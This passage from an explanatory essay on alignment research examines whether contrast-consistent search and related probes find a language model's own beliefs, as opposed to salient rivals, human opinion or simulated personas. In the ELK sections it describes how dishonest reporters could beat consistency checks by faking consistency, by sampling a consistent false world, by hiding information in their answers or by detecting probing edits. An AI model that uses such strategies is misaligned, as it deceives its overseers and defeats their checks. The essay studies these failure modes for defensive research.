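Roger also found that CCS probes are often inconsistent on questions outside their training set. Their loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of the best constant probe, but they could still answer correctly. For example, if the right answer is "Yes" and a probe outputs p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.7, both answers are probable according to the probe. The loss is (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.7² = 0.85, more than four times that of the constant probe. But the averaged prediction is ½(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the probe answers "Yes".

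Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that researchers can always include the questions of interest in the training set because training needs no labels. This is a reasonable defense of CCS as a way to sort answers into two groups. It is harder to reconcile with the original motivation, which was that consistency would identify what is true.

A simpler method gives similar results without the CCS loss. For each question, it takes the difference between the normalized activations of the "Yes" text and the "No" text. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and the method answers each question according to which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. In the original experiments, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues, who credit Emmons with pointing out how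 close the two methods are, found that PCA and CCS also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they report that dividing the differences into two clusters did about as well as CCS and varied much less between runs.

One might conclude that consistency is irrelevant, but PCA rewards a form of it implicitly. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two normalized texts along some direction. Normalization makes both average to zero, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

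Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻],

where E stands for the average over questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when s⁺ and s⁻ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The contrast pairs and the normalization thus do most of the work, and the particular loss matters little.

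Later work on the loss fits this account. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, designed a different loss that produces nearly the same probe as CCS at one setting and may produce a more accurate one at another. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of problem PCA solves, and got similar performance. Their version has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on where training starts.

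PCA also makes it possible to say more precisely what salience means here. In the simplified description of activations from the previous section, w is the direction that carries the product of a feature h and the answer. The difference between the two texts in a pair is then 2(h − h̄)w, and its variance along w is

4(1 − h̄²)|w|².

If the features are independent and their directions are orthogonal, PCA picks the feature with the largest value. Suppose truth has |w| = 1.5 and a balanced rival has |w| = 1. When the right answers are balanced, truth has a value of 9 and the rival has a value of 4, so PCA finds truth. When 90% of the right answers are "Yes", truth's value falls to 3.24 and PCA finds the rival, although the model represents truth just as strongly as before.

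CCS has the same weakness in practice. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when one correct answer is more common than the other, an imbalance the original experiments avoided. CCS is supposed to work without labels, but balancing the correct answers requires knowing them, which is impossible for questions nobody can answer.

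### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues directly tested what happens when a rival feature is more prominent than truth. They gave Chinchilla contrast pairs in which the same film review was followed by a sentence calling it "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added the same word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points.

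The unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when it was added. PCA and clustering instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes identified the extra word 100% of the time, while others did not. The reviews' sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less prominently than the extra word.

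The effect was weaker in some cases. On a dataset about the topics of texts, truth remained the more prominent feature in Chinchilla, and PCA and clustering mostly found it, although some CCS probes still found the added word "Banana". A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also less affected by the word. These exceptions are evidence against the claim that unsupervised methods always fail, but they support the idea that the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues then tested a more realistic distraction, the stated opinion of a character called Alice, and it had much the same effect.

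The extra word is the same in both halves of a pair, so the CCS probe detects the exclusive or of the word and the answer. It gives high scores to texts with "positive" and "Shed" and to texts with "negative" and "Banana", and low scores to the other two kinds. This works only if the model represents the exclusive or along its own direction. In a comment on the companion post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author said they had seen such a direction in plots they had not published.

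The experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* began as an attempt to refute this explanation. They used statements about the locations of cities. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A probe on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. It still worked after separate averages were subtracted for the statements with and without "not", as CCS does for "Yes" and "No". Shuffling the model's weights made the probe fail, so the direction seems to come from what the model learned and not just from the large number of dimensions.

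Comments on the post give two reasons for caution. First, some probes scored well below 50%, which should rarely happen in a sound test. Readers traced this to how the small dataset was split into training and test statements, and a rerun with 10,000 texts addressed that concern. Second, another researcher, using a different model and product reviews, could read each of two features with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive or with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting whether *either* feature is present, since that matches the exclusive or in three of the four cases. So models may not represent the exclusive or of every pair of features, and CCS can't pick one out in place of truth if the model doesn't represent it.

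The combinations were also less prominent than the features they came from. In LLaMA's activations, "not" appeared on the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" on the third, but their combination appeared only from about the sixth onward. "Banana" and "Shed" probably had an unusual advantage because they were the last words in the text, where the researchers read the activations.

### Sensitivity to wording

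The wording of the prompt can also change the results when nobody adds a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsupervised methods did poorly with a plain prompt. They did better, especially PCA and clustering, when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. Mentioning a careful professor in the instruction made little difference. The other models showed less of a pattern, and the original T5 mostly stayed at chance.

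An instruction like this may change what the model computes, so Farquhar and colleagues are too quick to argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on one. Burns and colleagues say that CCS needs the model to evaluate the truth of the text in front of it, and a model might do so only when the prompt gives it a reason to. On that reading, the probe does find truth when the model is evaluating it. In practice, though, we still have to check the answers against labels to find out which prompt works better.

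Roger found a case that is harder to explain in this way. He added a short phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer and ran CCS on the last layer of GPT-J. CCS became much less accurate, but a linear probe trained on labels did as well as before, so the information was still there. Using activations from eight layers earlier helped. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mostly contains what the model needs to predict the next word, and that an added phrase makes the truth of the earlier statement less relevant to that prediction.

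Farquhar and colleagues report that, after this work, five of the co-authors thought it more than 95% likely that CCS will *not* directly help to implement alignment strategies. For unsupervised consistency-based methods in general, they put that probability at about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance that a better method would directly help.

### Does one direction work for every kind of statement?

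Salience would matter less if models had a single truth direction that worked for all topics and sentence forms. Researchers could then search for it in many settings and discard any direction that appeared in only a few. The transfer between datasets in the original experiments is encouraging, but results with negated sentences have been less so.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes trained on labeled ordinary statements did poorly on negated ones. They also found, according to Farquhar and colleagues, that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Similarly, in LLaMA-2-13B, a truth probe trained on statements about cities that began with "Alice:" also worked on those that began with "Bob:", but a probe trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to statements with it.

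Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation in terms of two directions. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Roughly, the activations are

φ = c + t·g + t·s·r,

where g is a general truth direction and r is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. In a training set with only affirmative statements, s is always +1, so true and false statements differ along g + r and a probe learns that direction. Among negated statements, they differ along g − r. If g and r are orthogonal and equally long, these two directions are orthogonal as well, and the probe does no better than chance. If r is longer, the probe gets most negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement allows a probe to isolate g.

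Negation consistency could help distinguish a probe that reads g from one that reads only r. Between "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain", both t and s change sign, so t·s stays the same. A probe that read only r would therefore give both sentences the same number and fail the test, while a probe that read g would pass. Standard CCS pairs don't provide this test because they differ in "Yes" and "No", not in whether the statement contains a negation.

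More recent work suggests that what these searches find depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently, particularly under negation. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to more logically complex statements and to question answering. Models may also have a separate signal for whether a statement makes sense at all. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, could partly distinguish coherent statements from contradictions and paradoxes in a small model's activations, but used only 85 prompts.

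If this trend continues, the crude rivals should become easier to exclude, since a feature like the last word of a prompt won't predict truth across topics, negations and question formats. The opinions of a well-informed person would be harder to exclude, because they would predict truth across all of these, and every dataset in these experiments consists of questions whose answers people already know.

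## Can consistency separate what a model believes from what a human would say?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn to predict, and what people write depends on what they believe. A model can predict the rest of a horoscope or a news article better if it represents what the writer believes, whether or not the writer is right. The model should therefore have a feature for what humans would say, and that feature may be just as consistent as the model's own belief.

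In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a post that accompanied the CCS paper, Burns (2022) guessed that the language models of the time had a feature that very roughly tracked what a human would say is true, and no separate feature for what the model itself took to be true. If he was right, CCS did well in the original experiments because they tested it on questions people can answer, such as whether a film review is favorable. One reader asked why training would ever push a model beyond the worldview of generally accurate authors, since that worldview is enough to predict what they write. Burns replied that in many settings it probably wouldn't, but that in some settings knowing the truth improves predictions.

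### How human opinion passes

Suppose a thief has tampered with the SmartVault's camera, and a person watching the footage is 97% sure that the diamond is still on the pedestal. A probe for human opinion gives p⁺ = 0.97 and p⁻ = 0.03. If the model has represented the theft, a probe for its belief might give p⁺ = 0.03 and p⁻ = 0.97. Each pair of outputs sums to one, and the smaller output in each is 0.03, so both probes have a CCS loss of 0.0009.

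People contradict themselves, especially over long chains of reasoning, so a stricter test of consistency might separate their opinions from the model's beliefs. A commenter on Burns's post proposed checking which feature respects implication better. A feature that marks P and "if P then Q" as true should also mark Q as true. If more intelligent systems contradict themselves less, the more consistent feature in a superhuman model would probably represent the model's own beliefs. This test could distinguish those beliefs from what a careless person would say. But models also learn to predict textbooks and proofs, so a feature for what a careful expert would say might pass about as well as the one for the model's beliefs.

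Human answers can be consistent but inaccurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task of judging which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong, but the labels were right for only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of a smaller training set. A method that used no human labels got about 80% accuracy from a language model, as much as training on the correct labels did.

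### Comparing answers across scenarios

Christiano and colleagues considered a more demanding kind of consistency, which compares a reporter's answers across many scenarios. Correct labels alone don't favor the direct translator, which reports the predictor's knowledge, over the human simulator. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss, so that training should favor the reporter with the lower penalty. One candidate penalizes inconsistency across inputs.

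For example, two scenarios might involve nearly identical actions and footage, but with tampering obvious in only one. The human simulator reports tampering only in the obvious case. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, but a person who compares them has reason to be suspicious.

A numerical example in an appendix to the ELK report shows how a subtler check could work. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Overall, there is a 1% chance that the SmartVault stops him and a 1% chance that its actions tamper with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of the SmartVault's action sequences have a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor represents this mechanism and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. A human who notices X without understanding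 it still gives tampering a probability of 1%.

When X is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time, nearly always because of tampering. The human simulator starts from the footage. A human would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe, and either alone would explain the footage, so the simulator reports each about equally often and hardly ever reports both together.

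| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if they were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, in the reporter's answers | 0.5% | under 1% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and safety appear strongly negatively correlated, although nothing in the human's understanding of the vault connects them. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern. Penalizing this kind of correlation would therefore favor the direct translator, and people could do it without knowing which scenarios involved tampering.

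Faking consistency of this kind could be hard. If people choose the scenarios at random from an enormous set, a dishonest reporter has to make each answer fit with answers to questions it hasn't received. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, parties who try to convince a weaker verifier of some claim. Two provers who can't communicate have to give consistent answers without knowing what the verifier asked the other, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much wider class of problems than it is for a lone prover. The hope is that answering honestly would likewise be the way to stay consistent that takes a reporter the least computation.

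### Reporters that learn to look consistent

The counterexample is a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". Against the correlation check, it could work as follows:

1. Simulate the human's beliefs about the scenario, as before.
2. Search for suspicious patterns that this simulation would produce, such as the one between tampering and safety.
3. Shift the answers in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the footage.
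4. Repeat this until the penalty is low enough.

To shift the answers in the right direction, the reporter needs information about where the human's model of the world is wrong. It could get this by running the predictor on many scenarios, but if the predictor is huge, this may take more computation than honest translation. A model slightly better than the human's might be enough. If the human's model has size N, the predictor might have size 10¹²N and this intermediate model only 2N. The mistakes that the intermediate model reveals in the human's model are probably real, and finding them takes little computation.

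A reader of the report objected that an intermediate model of size 2N would miss most of what a predictor of size 10¹²N represents. It might detect the memory trick but not a stranger kind of hacking, so checks on scenarios with the stranger kind would expose the cheating reporter. The reply was that the intermediate model is likely to detect the largest discrepancies too, and these produce the most suspicious correlations. The cheating reporter would also have the advantage of being faster and simpler. And since humans are wrong about some correlations, the cheating reporter might look more consistent to them than the direct translator does.

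The objection seems strong to me for likely cases, because nobody gave much reason to think that doubling the size of the human's model would catch most of its errors. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor works, so one plausible case of failure is enough to reject a proposal. They call their own argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some consistency check gives honest translation a large advantage. They suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth by themselves. For logical consistency, the counting argument supports them, because a false labeling that describes a possible world passes every rule.

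A reporter can exploit this by picking a possible world and describing it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a reporter in its review of 197 proposals submitted to a contest in early 2022. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. The human simulator has to give the same answers whenever the footage is the same, so one could reward a reporter when its answers change with the predictor's internal state while the footage stays the same.

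But a reporter can react to that state without translating it. Suppose a person who sees the footage would think it 98% likely that the diamond is safe and 2% likely that a thief has replaced it with a fake. The reporter uses the predictor's activations as a seed to generate a random number. If the number falls in the top 2% of its range, the reporter describes a world where the diamond is fake. Otherwise, it describes one where the diamond is safe. The answers vary from case to case and match the human's probabilities on average, but they are unrelated to where the diamond is.

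This example defeats a contest entry about sensitivity, but it is just as damaging to logical consistency. Within a scenario, all the answers describe the same possible world, so no additional logical rule can expose the reporter.

Other entrants tried to make random answers useless by rewarding a reporter only if its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could then pass hidden information to the second AI through its answers to questions that people can't settle. Consistency rules make this harder because the reporter can no longer invent each answer separately, but it could still encode the information in its choice of which consistent world to describe. For example, events on the dark side of the moon have no bearing on the vault, so the reporter could choose what to say about them. People could easily avoid such irrelevant questions,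 but when tampering is plausible, the footage also doesn't settle whether it has occurred. The Alignment Research Center treats the idea that a reporter could do this efficiently as a substantial extra pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to entries that failed only under this assumption.

Editing the predictor's state doesn't clearly help either. One proposal was to find the smallest edit that makes the reporter answer "the diamond is gone", rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could monitor one small part of the computation for signs of such an edit. If it found one, it would decode the edit as a description of a hypothetical situation and answer as a human would about that situation. These answers would also pass all the consistency tests.

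Christiano and colleagues therefore became interested in *why* a reporter is consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's representations are, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent explanation of the footage. A method that could detect this difference might favor the translator even when both pass every check. They say this is probably the approach they are most excited about, but admit that they can't yet define a "reason" for consistency or say exactly how training would use one.

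### Burns's four hypotheses

Burns limits his argument to GPT-n, a future language model with far more knowledge than people have, and assumes that it isn't trying to hide its internal representations. He expects plain CCS to find the wrong feature in such a model quite easily. His argument that a better version could find what the model believes rests on four hypotheses.

The first is that the model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so are both useful for predicting many kinds of text. Whether Bill Gates would think so is rarely useful, unless the prompt is about him.

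A commenter thought the number of truth-like directions could be vastly larger. Suppose a model stored each of three unrelated statements along its own direction, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their negations as the same vectors with a minus sign. A probe with weights (1, −1, 1) would mark the first and third statements true and the second false, and would give every negation the opposite answer. Any other choice of signs would be equally consistent, so there would be 2³ = 8 truth-like directions, or 2^d for d statements. The commenter doubted that real models store individual statements this way, but thought they might store *groups* of statements this way, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Thirty such groups would give about a billion consistent combinations.

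Another commenter replied that a network has too few parameters to compute nearly that many features. This is true if a feature is something the network computes separately. But a CCS-style search can return any direction with a low loss, including combinations the network never uses, so the larger count is the one that matters for Burns's plan. Combinations of groups are also harder to dismiss than probes that memorize, because they would generalize to new statements within each group.

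The second hypothesis is that a search can list all the truth-like features. Burns suggests finding one, then looking for another that is also consistent but uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Roger's 20 directions show that probes can be at right angles and still give the same answers, so the search would have to measure the correlation between answers. But the features we most want to tell apart agree on most questions. If the model's belief and human opinion agree on 90% of a balanced set of questions, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A search that found human opinion first and then required zero correlation would miss the belief. It would be better to run the search on questions where the two are likely to differ.

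The third hypothesis is that the model's belief is on the list. Burns imagines a prompt with many correct answers to questions that no human can answer, followed by a new question of the same kind. If the model has the relevant knowledge, he expects it to give another correct answer, because that is the most likely continuation. To do this, it has to detect that the earlier answers were correct, so it needs some representation of their truth. This is a reasonable argument that a model *can* represent the truth of such statements, but a weaker one that it does so by default, since ordinary text contains few superhuman answers. Burns allows for this, adding that a suitable prompt or a change in training might be necessary.

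His fourth hypothesis is that one can make the final choice without labels. He usually imagines needing one to three more bits of information at this stage, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thinks even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would "probably" not be very different, and that narrowing the candidates this far may be almost the whole problem. If the billion combinations are real, the choice takes about 30 bits.

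### The 50/50 test

In the simplest case, only two candidates remain: what a human would say and what the model believes. Burns describes a test to tell them apart and credits the idea to Beth Barnes. The test uses questions that a superhuman model can answer but humans have no idea about. On these questions, the candidate for what a human would say should give "true" and "false" about 50% each, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1. The candidate whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 is the model's belief, and we can identify it without knowing any of the answers.

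The CCS loss would help separate a model's beliefs from human opinion on questions where people have no opinion. On these questions, a probe for human opinion gives p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25, while a confident probe's loss is near zero. If a fifth of the training questions were like this, they would add 0.05 to the human-opinion probe's average loss.

A linear probe's confidence on a single question can be misleading, because training can stretch its outputs toward 0 or 1. Suppose the human feature leans very slightly toward "true" on a hard question and the probe gives 0.52. Multiplying the probe's weights by 50 turns this into 0.98 without changing its direction. It is therefore better to compare the same probe's confidence on hard and easy questions. Stretching affects both, so a probe that tracks human opinion should still be much less confident on the hard ones.

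The questions must also leave people unsure. It isn't enough that people often get them wrong. In the blog experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the annotators did little better than chance but still gave definite answers. A feature that predicts people's answers could be confident on such questions even if a feature that predicts how sure people are is not.

A commenter objected that people can be confident in the cases that matter most. If they think they have all the relevant evidence, they will be sure of their answer even if someone has deceived them or they have missed a subtle fact that the model detects. On the SmartVault footage, the human feature gives 0.97, so the 50/50 test can't distinguish it from the model's belief. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which humans are known to have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this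 "might just work".

The reply answers the objection as it stood, but it assumes that a probe which reads the belief on the chosen questions also reads it when the footage fools people. That needn't be so. Let b be +1 if the model represents a statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let h be +1 if people accept the statement, −1 if they reject it and 0 if they have no opinion. If the model has a separate direction for each, a linear probe can read the mixture

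s = b + 2h.

This mixture is consistent because negating a statement flips the signs of both b and h. On questions beyond human knowledge, h is 0 and s equals b, so the probe is confident and gives the model's own answer. But for "the diamond is on the pedestal" after undetected tampering, b is −1 and h is +1, so s is +1 and the probe gives the human's answer.

The size of s is 3 when the model and people agree and only 1 on the hard questions. But the model is probably less certain about hard questions too, so we'd expect some drop even from a probe for its belief. I don't know how likely training is to produce a mixture like this. The Alignment Research Center expects a comparable result from one contest entry, which trains reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors. It thinks the reporters might translate honestly in some cases and simulate a human in others, depending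 on how the predictor stores the knowledge.

The test also requires a guess about how each rival behaves, so nobody could design a question to rule out a rival they don't know about. Canavan and colleagues point out that humans may be unable to detect some of the features that stand out more than truth.

For some purposes, it may be possible to avoid the choice. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would train many different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A commenter on Burns's post similarly suggested rejecting a plan if any sufficiently consistent and salient truth-like feature marks it as bad. If the model's belief is among the features, this should catch every plan that the model represents as bad, along with some false alarms. But this depends on the first hypothesis, because with a billion consistent combinations, almost any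 plan would be marked as bad by at least one.

### Supervision or simplicity?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, mostly agreed with Burns's post but questioned whether the absence of labels was the important part. He thought the core question was how simply the model represents truth. If a model represents truth along a single direction, he argued, reading off that direction is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, so ordinary training on human labels, with a preference for simple probes, should work too. If truth has no simple representation, he expected unsupervised methods to mostly fail as well.

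Most of the ELK counterexamples also depend on this, because they assume that translating the predictor's knowledge is more complicated or slower than simulating a human. The ELK report illustrates how that could happen with a predictor that represents the world as low-level physics. To count the people in a room, the translator would have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies. Each extra layer makes translation harder without making it harder to simulate a human.

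Burns replied that clustering and similar methods do rely on truth having a simple representation, but he hoped more broadly to combine enough properties that only the truth has all of them. He didn't expect human oversight to help much with this. Christiano thought that adding whatever labels one has could only make a method more likely to work. But he also said that if a method performs well only with the labels, one should suspect that it has overfitted to them. Both saw unsupervised methods as useful mainly for validation. Burns doubted that it would help to train a probe on labels and then check it for consistency, because passing the checks would add little information.

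Christiano and Burns gave fairly similar odds. Christiano gave better than even odds that reporting the truth will be simpler than using the same knowledge to produce whatever answer minimizes the loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his version of the hypothesis at about 75 to 80% and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. But most of Burns's probability came from the possibility that people could easily make a model represent truth by prompting it well or adjusting its training. He was evidently much less confident that models do this without any intervention.

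Christiano seems right that labels matter less than simplicity, but simplicity alone doesn't rule out a probe that finds what a human would say instead of what the model believes. He also suggested that other truth-like features wouldn't be a big problem, because a linear probe is far simpler than a process that calculates convincing answers. That argument works against a reporter that has to calculate the answers itself. But a language model may already have calculated what a human would say in order to predict text, in which case a linear probe for human opinion is as simple as one for belief. Burns guessed that in the models of 2022, human opinion was the feature with the simple representation. Christiano likewise found it unsurprising that a model would cleanly represent something close to its own output, and said this made the CCS results harder to interpret.

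### Knowledge without sentences

Christiano worried most that a model might have superhuman knowledge and never connect it to language, a concern Burns had also raised in the post. Some of a language model's knowledge could be like a Go program's, with no connection to language, if working out whether a given sentence is true rarely helps the model predict anything. Christiano thought the danger would grow once training on human text no longer tied a model's beliefs to what people say.

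The ELK report gives an example of how wide the gap could be. An AI might predict society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. It should be possible to translate these principles into statements about individual people, but the translation could be very complicated, and the AI wouldn't need it to make its predictions. The model might then have no feature for whether such statements are true, but have an easily found feature for what humans would say about them.

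The 50/50 test would give some warning of this, because no candidate would be confident on the questions beyond human knowledge, but it couldn't recover the missing knowledge. Burns's remedy is to prompt or train the model to evaluate the sentences. He expected this to be much easier than getting a model to output the truth, and it would be enough for his purposes.

The blog experiment modestly supports his optimism. The model was much better than the annotators at guessing an author's gender, and researchers could get at this ability through ordinary language without giving it any correct answers. But people understand the statement "a man wrote this post" and such statements often appear in text, so the model had many chances to connect what it had learned to those words. It would have less chance to do this for concepts that humans lack, because people haven't had the same opportunity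 to write about them.

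## Can consistency separate a model's beliefs from those of a persona it simulates?

The 50/50 test works only if people know less than the model does. A language model can also simulate a persona, a real or invented character whose views and speech it reproduces. The persona might be a flat-earther or a medieval physician, but it might also be an imaginary AI with superhuman knowledge. If the model represents what such an AI takes to be true, that representation could be as consistent as the model's own beliefs and just as confident on questions that no human can answer.

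### Why stronger logic doesn't help

A persona with a fully coherent world view accepts every claim that is true in a particular possible world and rejects all others. The counting argument therefore applies to it, and adding consistency rules excludes incoherent personas but not coherent ones.

The hardest persona to exclude is probably a near copy of the model. In the post that accompanied their critique of CCS, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a capable model might simulate an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question. They admit that this might sound perverse, but people often reason about what would follow if they were wrong. For example, a driver who is nearly sure that a bridge is open may still plan for it to be closed.

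Probability theory shows how little such a copy needs. Let A be the statement that a thief has taken the diamond from the SmartVault, and let P be the model's own probabilities. The copy assumes that A is false and gives every statement X the probability

P′(X) = P(X | not A) = P(X and not A) / P(not A).

These new probabilities obey all the rules of probability as long as P(not A) isn't zero. If X is independent of A, then P′(X) = P(X), so the copy disagrees with the model only about the theft and whatever bears on it. They agree exactly about chemistry or the weather, including the parts that people know nothing about. The 50/50 test can't distinguish the copy from the model, because they are confident on the same hard questions.

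Checking answers against known facts doesn't help much either. Given 100 logically independent basic sentences, 100 consistent labelings differ from the model's on exactly one of them, and 4,950 differ on exactly two. If people know the answers to 99 of these sentences, the labeling that differs from the model's only on the remaining one gets all 99 right whenever the model does.

All this assumes that a model's simulations are as coherent as its own beliefs. A commenter on Burns's post doubted this because there is less reason for a model to use computation to remove contradictions from imaginary worlds. People also find it much easier to tell the truth consistently than to describe an equally complicated fiction. This is a decent reason to expect contradictions in elaborate fictions. A flat-earther has to explain time zones, for example, and a model that simulates one may never make the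 explanations fit together. But the near copy gets almost all of its coherence from the model, so the argument gives little reason to expect contradictions there.

### How many personas are there?

Burns hoped that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Huben, an early critic of CCS, objected in 2022 that models are very good at role-play and could therefore represent hundreds. His examples include a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman liberal, who would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways. A majority vote among them wouldn't be safe, because the majority may be wrong.

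The number of features alone doesn't defeat Burns's plan, because choosing one out of 500 takes about nine bits of information, just under the ten that Burns thought manageable. Huben's stronger objection is that people would struggle to recognize the right feature in the list. He granted that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the other features, but wanted an experiment to show it.

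Farquhar and colleagues also expect many such features, for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. A layer with d dimensions can fit many features because, although at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, far more can be nearly so. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 0 is a right angle. Networks seem to use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

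Burns thinks a model has little reason to work out most personas' views unprompted, just as it has little reason to work out Bill Gates's opinions. He suggests that a model might infer which of several possible speakers are likely to have produced a text, and simulate only those. If so, his critics are counting the personas a model can represent across all prompts, while he is counting those it does represent on a given question. Both could be right, and it would then make sense to search with neutral prompts, where the model should represent few personas.

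A neutral prompt could still give a list of two or three candidates that doesn't contain the model's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that some features may appear only under a particular prompt, and that the model's own knowledge may be among them.

### Alice's stated opinion

The experiments with a character called Alice tested whether existing methods pick up a persona's view. In one, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla and introduced Alice as an expert on whether reviews are positive, adding that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. After each review, they stated her opinion, which they chose at random. They then asked "What do you think?" and formed a contrast pair by ending one version of the text with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative".

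CCS, PCA and clustering all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. The CCS probes were no longer divided, as they had been with "Banana" and "Shed". The review's sentiment was still visible in the activations as a smaller division within each of the two groups that Alice's opinion produced, and probes trained on labels still worked well.

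The researchers found similar results on two other datasets and at the other layers of Chinchilla that they tried. A single mention of Alice's opinion was also enough for T5. With the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her view several times before the methods reliably tracked it.

It isn't clear that any of these probes found a belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their probes may simply detect whether two words match. If Alice thinks a review is positive, only the text ending in "positive" repeats that word. Exactly one text in every pair contains a match, so a probe that detects matches passes the negation test perfectly, even if the model doesn't represent what Alice thinks. Or the probes may track which ending is more likely, since, according to the prompt, everybody copies her. One could test the matching explanation by giving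 her opinion in other words, such as "Alice would happily watch it again".

### Alice and the companies

The other experiment avoids the matching problem because Alice never states her opinion on the question at hand. The task is to say which of two topics a short text is about. Before the question, the prompt shows Alice answering three examples. In the ordinary version, she answers all three correctly. In the modified version, she is an anti-capitalist who answers correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, and the prompt states that she always answers wrongly about companies.

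Half of the test texts were about companies, and the rest were about 13 other topics. Let t be +1 if the right answer is choice 1 and −1 if it is choice 2, and let c be −1 for texts about companies and +1 for the others. Alice's answer is then t·c, which is wrong for texts about companies and correct for the others. It is exactly as consistent under negation as t is.

Each probe can be read in two ways, with true and false swapped, so Farquhar and colleagues chose between the readings using only the texts that were not about companies, where Alice is right. A probe that followed Alice would then be scored as wrong on the texts about companies.

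Almost half of the 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla did that, while still doing well on other topics. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting points. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers for companies too, although plots of the activations showed separate groups for company and non-company texts. The original T5 did poorly on the task under either prompt, and its CCS probes seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company. The instruction-trained T5 remained accurate under both prompts. The result was therefore clear only for CCS on Chinchilla, one of the three models tested.

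Calling t·c Alice's opinion is also a problem, because the prompt says she avoids the word "company" out of dislike for capitalism, even when it would be the usual answer. She presumably knows what the text is about, so the probes that followed her had found what she would *say*, and a feature for what she believes would have given the right answers. The experiment still shows that CCS can find a character's answers instead of the truth, but it is weaker evidence that models have consistent features for what characters believe.

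Farquhar and colleagues looked for more direct evidence and didn't find it. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS probes would match the beliefs of people who hold that stance. Most of the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. The researchers list several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and a wrong hypothesis. They also say that the probes definitely failed to carry over from the training data to the statements used to interpret them. Most of the researchers still thought the hypothesis 90 to 95% likely, and one put it at 75%, but they had been more confident before the experiment.

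### Can a simulated liar give itself away?

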